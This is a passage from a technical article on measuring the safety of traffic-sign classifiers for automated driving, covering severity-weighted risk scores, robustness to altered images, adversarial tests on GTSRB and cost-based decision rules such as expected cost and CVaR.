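| Majority vote | 16 | 60 | 92 | 220 | 860 |

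The weighted vote ranks second when a severe error has a weight of 2, ties for second at a weight of 10, and ranks fifth at 50. At a weight of 10 it beats the simple soft vote despite making one more severe error, and it falls behind only when the weight exceeds 27.

The main finding doesn't depend on the choice of 10. In the first split, the weighted soft vote made the fewest errors at both severity levels, so it has the lowest risk score with any positive weights. In the second, it has the lowest score whenever a severe error counts more than 1.5. Developers can check this for their own systems by calculating the ratio at which each pair of models has equal scores, then asking whether the true ratio could plausibly be on the other side of it.

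The true ratio could easily be far from 10. In the invented example of accident rates, a 40 → 70 error did a thousand times as much expected harm as a 40 → 30 error. At that ratio, for any two systems in the table with different numbers of severe errors, the one with fewer would rank higher.

Scoring level 0 errors as zero can also affect which method ranks higher. Judging from the accuracies, the weighted soft vote made about 62 level 0 errors on the second split, and the version with LLM weights made about 29. Their scores differ by 17 points. If just two of the weighted soft vote's extra level 0 errors belonged at level 2, they would add 20 points and reverse the order. This is plausible, because the severity matrix puts a stop sign read as "go right" at level 0.

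### Signs in the test set and signs on the road

Gao and colleagues describe $P_{ij}$ as the likelihood that a sign of class $i$ is classified as class $j$. To get that likelihood, they would have to divide by the number of images of class $i$. Their formula divides by the number of all images, so the risk score also depends on how common each sign is in the test set. Written out, with $N_i$ images of class $i$ and $N$ images in total,

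$$\text{risk score} = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{N} \sum_j S_{ij} \frac{C_{ij}}{N_i}$$

The fraction $N_i/N$ is the share of class $i$ in the test set, and a car won't necessarily encounter signs in the same proportions. Software engineers call the pattern of inputs a system receives in use its *operational profile*. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set represents this profile.

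GTSRB's class proportions depend partly on how Stallkamp and colleagues selected the images. They dropped rare classes, which reduced the number of classes from 70 to 43. They also required 30 images per sign, which at their camera's 25 frames a second excluded any sign in view for less than 1.2 seconds. Signs that the car passed quickly were therefore probably more likely to be excluded. These choices were sensible for a contest, but they make the class proportions a poor guide to what a car on a given route will encounter.

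The remedy is simple. Ferrer notes that the class shares in a formula like this don't have to come from the test set. An engineer can replace $N_i/N$ with $f_i$, the share of class $i$ among the signs the car will pass, and keep the measured error rates:

$$\text{reweighted risk score} = \sum_i f_i \sum_j S_{ij} \frac{C_{ij}}{N_i}$$

Two hypothetical classifiers, G and H, classify the same test set of 100 images of 40 mph signs and 100 of 70 mph signs. G reads four of the 40 mph signs as 70, and H reads six of the 70 mph signs as 40. Both types of error have a severity of 10 in this example.

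| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score on the test set | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| In a town where 95% of these signs are 40s | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| On a route where 20% are 40s | 0.08 | 0.48 |

G has the lower risk score on the test set, but in the town its risk is about 13 times as high as H's. Their risks are equal when 60% of the signs are 40s.

A carmaker may not know where its customers will drive. Doctors have a similar problem when they use a model in a hospital where a disease is more or less common than in the test data. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose setting a lower and an upper limit on how common the disease could be, and averaging the cost-weighted performance over that range. Their method covers only two classes, such as ill and healthy, and they note that it is difficult to extend to more because each pair of classes has its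 own cost. A safety engineer might also prefer the worst value in the range to the average, because low risk on motorways doesn't make a car safer if it is only driven in one town.

Reweighting assumes that each class has the same error rate on the road as in the test. Flores and colleagues explicitly assume that the mix of classes changes but the examples within each class look the same. This assumption fails if the 40 signs in the town are dirtier or more often hidden by parked lorries than those in the test set. Reweighting can also magnify the effect of chance. If a class with 60 test images makes up 20% of the signs on a route, one error in that class counts about 42 times as much as it would in the unweighted GTSRB score. A confusion that never occurred in the test still adds nothing to the score, however common the sign is.

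### Ceilings and averages

In a risk score, a reduction in minor errors can offset severe ones. If a severe error counts ten times as much as a minor one, a developer who eliminates eleven minor errors but introduces one severe error improves the score.

Trading severe errors against minor ones is reasonable if the numbers measure harm. If one severe error does as much harm as ten minor ones, a classifier that makes one severe error does less harm than one that makes eleven minor errors. But the values 0, 1 and 10 are a rough ranking, not measurements of how much harm each error does. The harm also falls on different people. A pedestrian in a 40 mph street gains nothing when the car stops misreading motorway speed limits as too low, and safety engineers normally have to show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable separately.

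An average also doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one confusion. The weighted soft vote made 11 severe errors in the first split, and its risk score would be the same whether these were 11 different confusions or the same confusion 11 times. If it was the same confusion, the system would be misreading one kind of sign in a dangerous way about 7% of the time, because the evaluation half has about 147 images per class.

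The remedy is to set a ceiling for each severe confusion, so that a good result elsewhere can't compensate:

$$\frac{C_{ij}}{N_i} \leq t_{ij} \quad \text{for every severe confusion } i \to j$$

Checking a ceiling takes far more data than checking an average. About 100 of the 1,806 confusions in the GTSRB severity matrix are at level 2. By the rule of three, even zero errors on 147 independent images shows only that a confusion's rate is below about 2%. Engineers can reduce the number of ceilings by grouping confusions that lead to the same hazard, as the speed-sign requirement does.

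Engineers would also need a minimum recall for each class, like the 90% clause in the speed-sign requirement, to rule out a classifier that labels every sign "danger". They could reject classifiers that exceed a ceiling or fall below a minimum recall, then use the reweighted risk score to choose among the rest.

Whichever rule evaluators use, they should publish the number of errors at each severity level as well as the score. On the second split, the weighted vote and the LLM-weighted soft vote both have a safety score of 97.15%, but one made 16 severe, 25 minor and about 75 harmless errors, while the other made 14, 45 and about 29. With these counts, a reader who thinks that a severe error should have a weight of 50, or that some of the "harmless" errors aren't harmless, can recalculate the comparison. Readers can also see the mismatches in the first table only because Gao and colleagues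 published the counts of severe and minor errors.

### Scoring the failures that a robot misses

Other metrics are calculated only from the dangerous events and measure how many of them the model caught. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) uses two such metrics for a model that warns when a wheeled robot is about to have a navigation failure. It assigns each failure a cost: 1 for straying more than 3 metres from the direct route, 5 for coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle (a near-miss), and 25 for a collision.

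*High-severity recall* is the share of failures costing 5 or more that the model predicts. *Cost detection rate* takes all failures into account but weights them by cost:

$$\text{cost detection rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{total cost of the missed failures}}{\text{total cost of all failures}}$$

Cost detection rate and high-severity recall can rank models differently. Suppose a test has ten deviations, ten near-misses and two collisions, with a total cost of 110. A model that misses one collision has a cost detection rate of 77%, and so does a model that misses five near-misses. High-severity recall is 92% for the first model and 58% for the second, so it ranks the model that missed the collision higher, because it counts a collision and a near-miss equally. The cost detection rates are equal only because five near-misses cost exactly as much as one collision, so this metric depends on the chosen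 costs, just as the risk score does.

Neither metric changes if someone adds thousands of easy, uneventful examples to the test set, whereas a risk score would fall because it divides by the total number of examples. But neither metric counts false alarms, so a model that always raised the alarm would score 100% on both.

Ferzana simulated 2,000 drives through an arena with eight obstacles. Every few tenths of a second, the model had to predict whether the robot would fail within the next five seconds. She compared several ways of making a simple model, logistic regression, more cautious:

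- The baseline compensated only for failures being rare.
- A second version used a lower alarm threshold.
- A third gave costly failures more weight in training, so that a near-miss counted 11 times as much as an uneventful moment.
- An "adaptive" version increased the weights further when the robot was moving fast, was close to an obstacle or had unreliable sensor readings.

| Version | High-severity recall | Cost detection rate | Missed cost | False-alarm rate |
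|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.1% | 86.0% | 1,940 | 14.3% |
| Lower threshold | 91.8% | 92.4% | 1,044 | 23.7% |
| Fixed cost weights | 98.5% | 97.7% | 313 | 33.3% |
| Adaptive weights | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82 | 49.9% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful moments in which the model raised an alarm. It rises with every improvement in the other columns, so a fair comparison needs the same false-alarm rate for each version. When Ferzana set the thresholds so that both weighted versions had a rate of about 33%, high-severity recall was 98.6% with adaptive weights and 98.4% with fixed ones. She concludes that most of the adaptive version's gain came from raising more alarms. She doesn't report the same check for the baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the increase from 85.1% to 98.5% also came from raising more alarms.

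Test-set frequencies are a problem here as well. Ferzana kept all the failures but only about one in nine of the uneventful moments, so failures made up 43% of the evaluation data, compared with about 8% of the original simulation. With fixed cost weights, 69% of the alarms in the evaluation data were correct. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same at the original proportions, that share would fall to about 20%. For the baseline, it would fall from 83% to about 34%.

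Using a better model helped more than changing the weights. XGBoost, which combines hundreds of decision trees, had a high-severity recall of 99.8% and a missed cost of 24 without cost weighting. In the evaluation data, 98% of its alarms were correct. Adding cost weights reduced the missed cost to 7.

No simulated robot in the main experiment hit anything, so all the "high-severity" failures were near-misses. Ferzana therefore ran another 600 drives with a less careful controller, and 108 of them ended in a collision. The logistic regression baseline predicted 85.0% of the moments leading up to a collision. Fixed weights raised this to 96.6%, and adaptive weights to 98.4%. But with adaptive weights the model raised an alarm in 79.9% of uneventful moments, compared with 41.3% with fixed weights. Ferzana considers fixed weights more practical for most robots.

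## Robustness to altered inputs

The risk score and the ceilings both use unaltered camera images. On the road, a 40 sign may hang at an angle, carry a sticker or face into low sun, and a classifier that labelled every test image correctly may still mislabel it.

### How far away is the nearest wrong answer?

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, give a formal definition of point robustness, the size of the smallest change that alters the answer for a given image. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for image $x$, its point robustness is

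$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\epsilon \geq 0 : f(x') \neq f(x) \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon\}$$

The double bars stand for a distance between two images, and readers can't interpret the number unless engineers say which distance they used. Bastani and colleagues use the largest change to any single pixel value ($L_\infty$), on a scale from 0 to 255. Other common choices are the square root of the summed squared changes ($L_2$) and the number of pixels that change at all ($L_0$). A small white sticker on a dark part of a sign is a very large change under $L_\infty$ but a small one under $L_0$.

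The definition of point robustness compares the classifier's answer for the altered image with its answer for the original, not with the true class. A stop sign that the classifier consistently misreads as "go right" can therefore have high point robustness. To avoid this, engineers can set point robustness to zero for any image that the classifier misreads before it is altered.

Point robustness is measured on one image at a time, so engineers also need a way to summarise robustness across a whole test set. For example, two hypothetical classifiers, J and K, both correctly classify the same ten images of stop signs.

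| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Point robustness of the ten images | nine at 24, one at 1 | all at 15 |
| Average | 21.7 | 15 |
| Share that survive any change of up to 8 | 90% | 100% |
| Share that survive any change of up to 20 | 90% | 0% |

J has the better average, but a change of one level in 255, too small for anyone to see, can make it miss one of the stop signs. The share of images still classified correctly after a fixed change reveals this weakness at a strength of 8, but at 20 it makes J look far better than K. Engineers should therefore report this share at several strengths, along with the smallest change that makes each model miss a sign.

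Bastani and colleagues propose two summary statistics. *Adversarial frequency* is the share of images whose point robustness is at most $\epsilon$. *Adversarial severity* is the average point robustness of those images. For $\epsilon = 20$, J has a frequency of 10% and a severity of 1, while K has 100% and 15. "Severity" here measures distance, not harm, and a lower value is worse. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats this view. In a car, though, a rare failure may kill someone, so J's severity of 1 deserves as much attention as its frequency of 10%.

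Computing point robustness exactly is usually intractable for a neural network, so researchers search for altered images that change the network's answer. Any such image puts an upper limit on the point robustness, but a closer one may exist, so the search can mislead. Bastani and colleagues retrained a handwritten-digit network on altered images found by an existing search method. The new network appeared more robust than the old one when measured with that method, but not when measured with their own, more accurate method. A safety argument needs a lower limit on the point robustness, which requires a proof.

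### Random changes and worst-case changes

Nobody chooses a camera's noise to fool a classifier, so engineers may care more about how often random changes cause an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call this *probabilistic robustness*. For an image $x$ of class $y$, it is the probability

$$PR(x) = P\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a random change from a distribution that the engineers specify.

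Probabilistic and point robustness can differ greatly. Suppose the stop sign that J misreads after a change of one level is an image of 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,912 values. For simplicity, suppose also that every value affects the classifier's decision equally and that the effects add up. The worst change moves every value by one level in the harmful direction, for a total effect of 6,912. If each value instead moves up or down by 20 levels at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total is only $20 \times \sqrt{6912} \approx 1{,}660$. A harmful total of 6,912 would be about 4.2 times the typical size, which happens roughly once in 60,000 tries, so random noise twenty times as strong as the worst-case change would almost never make J misread the sign.

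*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes the same contrast in real networks, which are more complicated. They seem robust to random noise, yet for virtually any image there is some direction in which a very small change alters the network's answer.

Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic measure more practical because many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level. But averaging it over a test set could again hide a fragile stop sign. Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, avoid this by setting a limit for each image. An image passes if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the possible small alterations change the model's answer, and the score is the share of images that pass. They try random alterations on each image until an exact binomial test shows with high confidence whether the rate of changed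 answers is above or below the limit.

By the rule of three, if an image is tested with about 30,000 random changes and none causes a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate under such changes is below about 1 in 10,000. This is more practical than finding 30,000 signposts, because a computer can generate as many independent changes as the test needs.

Mu and Lim also correct the score for mistakes by the test itself, but their formula has a plus sign where the law of total probability requires a minus. This error makes their lower limit more cautious than necessary. If 90% of images pass and the test is wrong up to 5% of the time, their formula gives a lower limit of 81% instead of 89%.

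They applied the measure to networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and planes. These are three of the seven training methods they compared.

| Training method | Accuracy | Attacks withstood | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 84.20% |
| On worst-case changes | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.90% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.82% | 0.71% | 90.63% |

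The standard network fails under almost every attack but handles random changes well, so a developer who reported only one of these results could make it look either hopeless or fairly safe.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who compared 229 models on seven image collections. They found that training on worst-case changes usually improves both kinds of robustness, and usually by more than methods designed for random changes. In Mu and Lim's results, it slightly lowers the probabilistic score. The conflict may come from images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. Mu and Lim seem to count these images as failures, since none of their scores exceeds the accuracy. Dividing each score by the accuracy gives 89% for standard training, 98% for training on worst-case changes and 97% for the probabilistic method. Training on worst-case changes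 does best on this measure, but the network classifies fewer unaltered images correctly.

### Sign classifiers under rotation, stickers and changing light

In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested changes closer to what a car encounters. They trained two networks on GTSRB, with accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%. Their *robustness score* is the share of correctly read signs for which they found no harmful change of a given kind. For example, if they allow rotations of up to 15 degrees, a sign fails if they find even one harmful angle in that range.

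Both networks scored at least 93.9% under random (Gaussian) noise, rotation, and uniform changes in brightness or hue. Both were much less robust when every pixel could change independently by a limited amount, and the more accurate network did worse. It was robust on almost none of the signs, compared with about half for the less accurate one.

The networks' good scores for rotation and brightness partly reflect how they were trained. Berghoff and colleagues had randomly rotated the training images by up to 15 degrees and varied their colours, and they note that robustness to a change partly correlated with how well the training data represented it. When they brightened some parts of a sign and darkened others, as sunlight and reflections can, both networks became much more fragile. Both were also very fragile when a single sticker could appear anywhere on the sign.

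When Berghoff and colleagues only shifted the signs within the image, 94.7% of the signs passed every test. The figure was 93.0% when they only rescaled the signs, and 85.5% when they could do both. At most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of the signs failed at least one of the separate tests, but 14.5% failed the combined one. So at least 2.2% of the signs passed every tested shift and every tested rescaling but failed when the two were combined, and testing each change separately can't find them.

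Berghoff and colleagues had limited resources for training and expect carmakers' networks to be more robust. Their score also counts every wrong label equally.

### Distance to the nearest severe confusion

Point robustness has the same weakness, because the nearest wrong answer may be harmless. Engineers can instead measure the distance to each wrong answer separately. Bastani and colleagues already do this as a step in their calculation. They define $\rho(x, \ell)$ as the smallest change that makes the classifier answer $\ell$, and point robustness is the smallest of these distances. If $F_i$ is again the set of forbidden answers for true class $i$, the distance to the nearest severe confusion is

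$$\rho_{\text{severe}}(x) = \min_{\ell \in F_i} \rho(x, \ell)$$

Two more invented classifiers, L and M, read the same 40 mph sign correctly. The speed-sign requirement forbids reading this sign as "60" or "70".

| Smallest change that produces the answer | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| "20" | 17 | 20 |
| "30" | 4 | 12 |
| "50" | 6 | 11 |
| "60" | 14 | 10 |
| "70" | 19 | 9 |
| **Point robustness** | 4 | 9 |
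| **Distance to the nearest severe confusion** | 14 | 9 |

M has more than twice the point robustness of L, but a smaller change can make it tell the car to drive at 70.

Engineers can adapt the probabilistic measure in the same way. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines an error by comparing the network's raw score for the true class with its highest score for any other class. For severe errors, the comparison should be between the highest score for a forbidden class and the highest score for any permitted one:

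$$\max_{\ell \in F_i} z_\ell(x') - \max_{\ell \notin F_i} z_\ell(x') \geq 0$$

Here $z_\ell(x')$ is the raw score for class $\ell$ on the altered image. Checking whether "70" scores higher than "40" isn't enough, because "30" might score higher than both, and then the car would only slow down.

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) combines this idea with proof. Its method calculates a guaranteed limit on how far any input change of a given size can move the network's scores. The paper defines the *cost-sensitive robust error* as the share of images in the classes of interest for which the method can't rule out a costly misclassification. The share of images that can actually be altered to cause one may be lower, since failing to find a proof doesn't mean a harmful change exists.

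When a network was trained on handwritten digits to resist all confusions equally, 1 → 9 couldn't be ruled out for 0.26% of the 1s, and 9 → 4 couldn't be ruled out for 10% of the 9s. A single overall figure would have hidden this large difference. Training a network specifically against 4 → 9 reduced the share of 4s for which that confusion couldn't be ruled out from 10.08% to 1.02%. The ordinary error rate also fell slightly, from 3.39% to 3.00%.

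One of their experiments is close to the speed-limit problem. With a cheque forger in mind, they assigned a cost only when a digit was misread as a higher one, and set it to the square of the difference. Reading a 3 as an 8 has a cost of 25, and the reverse has none. Training with these costs cut the average *robust cost* from 2.245 to 0.947, while the ordinary error rate rose from 3.39% to 3.47%. The robust cost adds up the costs of all the misreadings they can't rule out for an image, although the classifier can make only one at a time. An engineer who wants the worst case could use the largest of these costs instead.

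Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their method works only for "toy models". Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extend the idea to larger networks. In the version that appeared in 2025, they use a technique called *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The shares of the vote give a guaranteed $L_2$ distance within which the answer cannot change:

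$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{top}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{next}})\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_{\text{top}}$ and $p_{\text{next}}$ are the two largest shares, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. To find the guaranteed distance to a costly confusion, Xin and colleagues replace $p_{\text{next}}$ with the largest share for any costly class.

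Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and the noisy copies of a 40 sign give 80% "40", 18% "30", 1% "60" and 1% "70". The ordinary guaranteed distance is

$$0.25 \times (0.84 + 0.92) = 0.44$$

and the distance for a severe confusion is

$$0.25 \times (0.84 + 2.33) = 0.79$$

The second distance is never smaller than the first, because every severe confusion is also an error. In practice, the shares come from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

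Xin and colleagues set every guaranteed distance to zero if the classifier misreads the original image. This treats a 40 misread as 30 as if it had been misread as 70. Their formula would still give a sensible distance to "70" in that case, and a safety engineer might prefer to use that distance.

For one costly confusion on CIFAR-10, the best of the ordinary training methods guaranteed 58.0% of the relevant images against changes up to a distance of 0.5. Training that targeted this confusion raised the figure to 92.4%, and raised accuracy from 65.7% to 67.3%. A second test, on photographs of skin lesions, made reading a malignant lesion as benign ten times as costly as the reverse. One ordinary method reached 83.1% accuracy but found only 0.8% of the malignant lesions. The cost-sensitive method reached 83.2% accuracy and found 41.3% of them, still missing more than half.

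### Which confusions is a network prone to?

Checking the distance to every wrong class for every image takes a lot of computation. *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, 2021) offers a quicker way to find likely confusions. For each of the 43 classes in GTSRB, the researchers collected the network's raw scores on the training images and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to them. They then measured how close each pair of distributions was and treated classes with closer distributions as easier to confuse. They put the top quarter of the 1,806 possible confusions in a "high" group, the bottom quarter in a "low" group and the rest in a "moderate" group.

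The network misread 388 of 10,000 test images. The high group accounted for 284 of these errors, the moderate group for 103 and the low group for one. The pattern held when Agarwal and colleagues altered the images.

| Test images | Errors | Share in the high group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 388 | 73% |
| Changed contrast | 415 | 72% |
| Blur | 565 | 75% |
| Changed brightness | 704 | 76% |
| Random noise | 788 | 72% |

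Random noise doubled the number of errors but hardly changed the share of them in the high group. An engineer could therefore use the ranking to decide which confusions to test most thoroughly in bad conditions.

The ranking measures how likely a confusion is, not how much harm it does. Danger signs, for example, were most often misread as other danger signs, and many of these call for similar caution. The ranking is also symmetric, so misreading 40 as 70 gets the same rank as misreading 70 as 40. Engineers would have to compare the ranking with a severity matrix and start with the confusions that rank high on both.

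Agarwal and colleagues also tried to catch the errors with extra networks that check the sign's shape, colours and exact type. The system answers only if these agree with the main network. It gave no answer for 5.61% of the original images and was wrong on 0.69% of the rest, compared with 3.88% for the main network alone. It caught 94% of the errors in the moderate group but only 79% in the high group. Speed limits are difficult for this design because they all have the same shape and colours. If the main network reads a 50 as an 80, the shape and colour networks will normally agree with it, so only the network that checks the exact type can catch the mistake.

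### Severe errors under attack

Gao and colleagues tested projected gradient descent and a weaker attack that changes the image in a single step. The strength of each attack is the limit on how much it can change any pixel value. At a strength of 0.03, the weaker attack lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on GTSRB by less than 1 percentage point. The table shows the results for projected gradient descent at the same strength on both GTSRB and ArTS.

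| Signs | Network | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 56.77% | 195 | 1,522 |
| GTSRB | EfficientNetB0 | 55.47% | 118 | 1,497 |
| ArTS | VGG16 | 90.24% | 26 | 238 |
| ArTS | EfficientNetB0 | 92.14% | 40 | 220 |

On both sets of signs, the more accurate network made a greater number of severe errors. That network was VGG16 on GTSRB and EfficientNetB0 on ArTS, so neither design is safer in general.

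The difference on GTSRB is probably real. Even if the repeated images of each sign make the counts twice as variable as independent errors would, a gap of 77 is more than twice what chance would typically produce. The gap of 14 on ArTS is much weaker evidence. Both reversals also appear at a strength of 0.05, but this adds little evidence because Gao and colleagues used the same networks and original images.

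A comparison of voting methods gives a more extreme example. Under the stronger attack at 0.03, the majority vote classified 61.74% of the GTSRB images correctly and made 338 severe errors. The weighted vote classified slightly fewer correctly, 60.74%, but made only 62 severe errors. The majority vote likely made more severe errors because it uses AlexNet's prediction when all three networks disagree, and AlexNet alone made 539.

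These tests don't show how the votes would perform against an attack designed for them. The weighted vote matched EfficientNetB0 exactly on unaltered images, but on attacked images it was about 5 percentage points more accurate and made 62 severe errors instead of 118, so the two tests probably used different altered images. If Gao and colleagues created the images for the voting test to fool AlexNet, for instance, the other networks would have been able to classify them more easily.

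The counts of severe errors may also understate the worst case. As Gao and colleagues describe them, the attacks search for any misclassification, not just severe ones. The stronger attack reduced the share of VGG16's errors on GTSRB that were severe from about 12% to about 7%, because most of the new errors were less serious. If the attack had targeted severe errors, an image that became a harmless error might have become a severe one.

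The search can also miss errors. On ArTS, EfficientNetB0's accuracy rose from 92.14% to 92.21% when the strength increased from 0.03 to 0.05. True worst-case accuracy can't rise as the strength increases, because the larger limit allows every change the smaller one does.

### Do small pixel changes stand for rain, dirt and glare?

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, a strength of 0.03 lets each value change by about 8 levels out of 255. Many real changes are far larger. If glare turns a dark patch of 10 by 10 pixels white, the $L_\infty$ distance is 1, or 33 times that limit. The $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{300} \approx 17$, because 300 colour values each change by 1. That is about 35 times the distance of 0.5 for which Xin and colleagues give guarantees. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over an image of 48 by 48 pixels changes each value by only about 1.5 levels.

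Pixel distance also overstates some harmless changes. Moving the whole image sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along every edge, although a person would hardly notice. Zhang and Evans themselves say that such distances do not adequately measure how similar two images look.

Results from Berghoff and colleagues show that testing a network against one kind of change reveals little about how it handles another. Their networks withstood random noise on at least 93.9% of signs but were very fragile against stickers. Berghoff and colleagues also warn that mathematical proofs of robustness mostly cover small pixel changes and can give "a false sense of security".

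Dirt on the lens also stays in place from frame to frame, unlike random noise, so combining frames gives less protection against it.

Small pixel changes are still a reasonable test if someone might tamper with the images themselves, and random pixel changes can represent some of the camera's sensor noise. For rain, dirt and glare, engineers can still use point robustness but measure the distance in physical units. For example, they could find the smallest tilt, in degrees, or the smallest share of the sign covered by dirt, that makes a classifier read a 40 as 60 or 70. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) uses "robustness curves" to compare robustness within and between datasets. Its measure is for models that output a number, such as a car's position in its lane. For a sign classifier, a similar curve could show the share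 of severe errors at each angle or each amount of dirt.

Testing tilts of up to 10 degrees either way in half-degree steps requires 41 versions of each image. Combining every tilt with 41 levels of brightness and 41 levels of blur requires 68,921 versions. Engineers would probably have to test a random sample of the combinations, which could miss a rare severe error. They would also need real photographs to check that the simulated dirt and glare look like what the camera will record.

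## Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

A classifier's most probable label isn't always the safest answer. The classifier gives every label a probability, and a car can use all of these probabilities to choose a safer answer without any retraining.

Suppose a network classifies a blurred speed-limit sign and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "70", 0.3 to "40" and 0.2 to "30". The usual rule of picking the most probable class gives 70, although there is an even chance that the true limit is lower.

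### The rule

The *expected cost* of an answer is its average cost, weighted by the probability of each true class. If $p_i$ is the probability that the sign belongs to class $i$, and $S_{ij}$ is the cost of reading class $i$ as class $j$, then

$$\text{expected cost of answering } j = \sum_i p_i \, S_{ij}$$

and the rule picks the answer with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a limit read too high costs 10 and a limit read too low costs 1.

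| Answer | True limit 70 (probability 0.5) | True limit 40 (0.3) | True limit 30 (0.2) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Under this rule, the answer is 30, the least probable of the three. It has an 80% chance of being wrong, but if it is, the car would only drive too slowly.

Ferrer shows that picking the most probable label minimises the expected cost only if all errors cost the same. If every error costs 1, an answer's expected cost is one minus its probability, so the most probable answer has the lowest expected cost. A car that always uses the most probable label therefore treats misreading 40 as 70 as no worse than misreading 40 as 30. The same applies to severity-weighted voting.

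When only two labels are possible, the rule becomes a probability threshold. If the sign is either a 40 or a 70, and $p$ is the probability of 70, then answering 70 has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$ and answering 40 has an expected cost of $p$. The car should answer 70 only if $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%.

### A car that is nearly always slow

Suppose the image is clearer, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.88 to "70", 0.10 to "40" and 0.02 to "30". The expected costs are 1.2 for answering 70, 1.08 for 40 and 0.98 for 30, so the rule still selects 30. On a motorway, the car would brake from 70 to 30 even though the network assigned an 88% probability to a limit of 70.

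With these costs, a car that ignores the signs can score better than one that reads most of them correctly. If a route has equal numbers of 30, 40 and 70 signs, always answering 30 has an average cost of 0.67. A classifier that reads 93% of the signs correctly and the other 7% too high has an average cost of 0.70.

The problem is that a cost of 1 for every limit read too low ignores the danger to the cars behind. Suppose reading 70 as 40 costs 5 and reading 70 as 30 costs 8, while the other costs stay the same.

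| Answer | Expected cost, blurred image | Expected cost, clearer image |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 7.1 |

The rule now gives 70 for the clearer image. It still gives 30 for the blurred one, but by a small margin. If the cost of 70 → 30 were 9 instead of 8, the rule would give 40 for the blurred image.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule needs accurate probabilities. Suppose a network gives 0.95 to "70" and 0.05 to "40", but only 85% of the signs with these scores are really 70s. Under the original costs of 10 and 1, answering 70 appears to cost 0.5 and answering 40 appears to cost 0.95. The true expected costs are 1.5 and 0.85, so the rule answers 70 when it should answer 40. Testing the accuracy of the most probable label wouldn't reveal this problem, because "70" is the most probable label either way.

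Ferrer points out that a network's probabilities also depend on the mix of classes in its training data. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of 40 and 70 signs gives a sign a 0.9 probability of being a 70, or odds of 9 to 1. In a town where 95% of these signs are 40s, we have to multiply those odds by 5/95, which lowers the probability to 32%.

Developers can often correct the probabilities by learning a simple rescaling from separate data. Ferrer defines a classifier as calibrated for a set of costs if no rescaling of its outputs would lower the average cost of its decisions. Developers can therefore check for miscalibration by comparing the average cost of the rule's answers on a test set with that of the most probable labels. If the rule's answers have a clearly higher average cost, the probabilities are miscalibrated.

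### Judging an answer by its worst cases

Because expected cost is an average, many harmless outcomes can outweigh a rare severe one. Liu and colleagues instead use *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which is the mean cost in the worst share of cases, here the worst 10%. Their method has four steps:

1. As the car approaches a sign, the network classifies several images in quick succession. Its probabilities vary from image to image because of noise.
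2. The system fits a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how a set of probabilities adding up to 1 varies. From this it calculates how often each label would come top.
3. For each possible answer, it looks up what the answer would cost if each of those top labels were the true sign, and calculates the CVaR.
4. It picks the answer with the lowest CVaR.

Suppose "70" ranks first 94% of the time, "40" 4% and "30" 2%, and the costs are again 10 for an answer that is too high and 1 for an answer that is too low.

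| Answer | Mean cost | Mean cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 1.14 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

For an answer of 70, the worst 10% of cases are the 6% that cost 10 and another 4% that cost nothing, so their mean cost is 6.0. An answer of 70 has the lowest mean cost overall, but 30 has the lowest CVaR.

In general, let $c_1 > c_2 > \dots$ be the possible costs of an answer, with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the worst share. If the $v$ highest costs fit entirely within that share, then

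$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{v} c_k q_k + c_{v+1}\left(\varepsilon - \sum_{k=1}^{v} q_k\right)\right]$$

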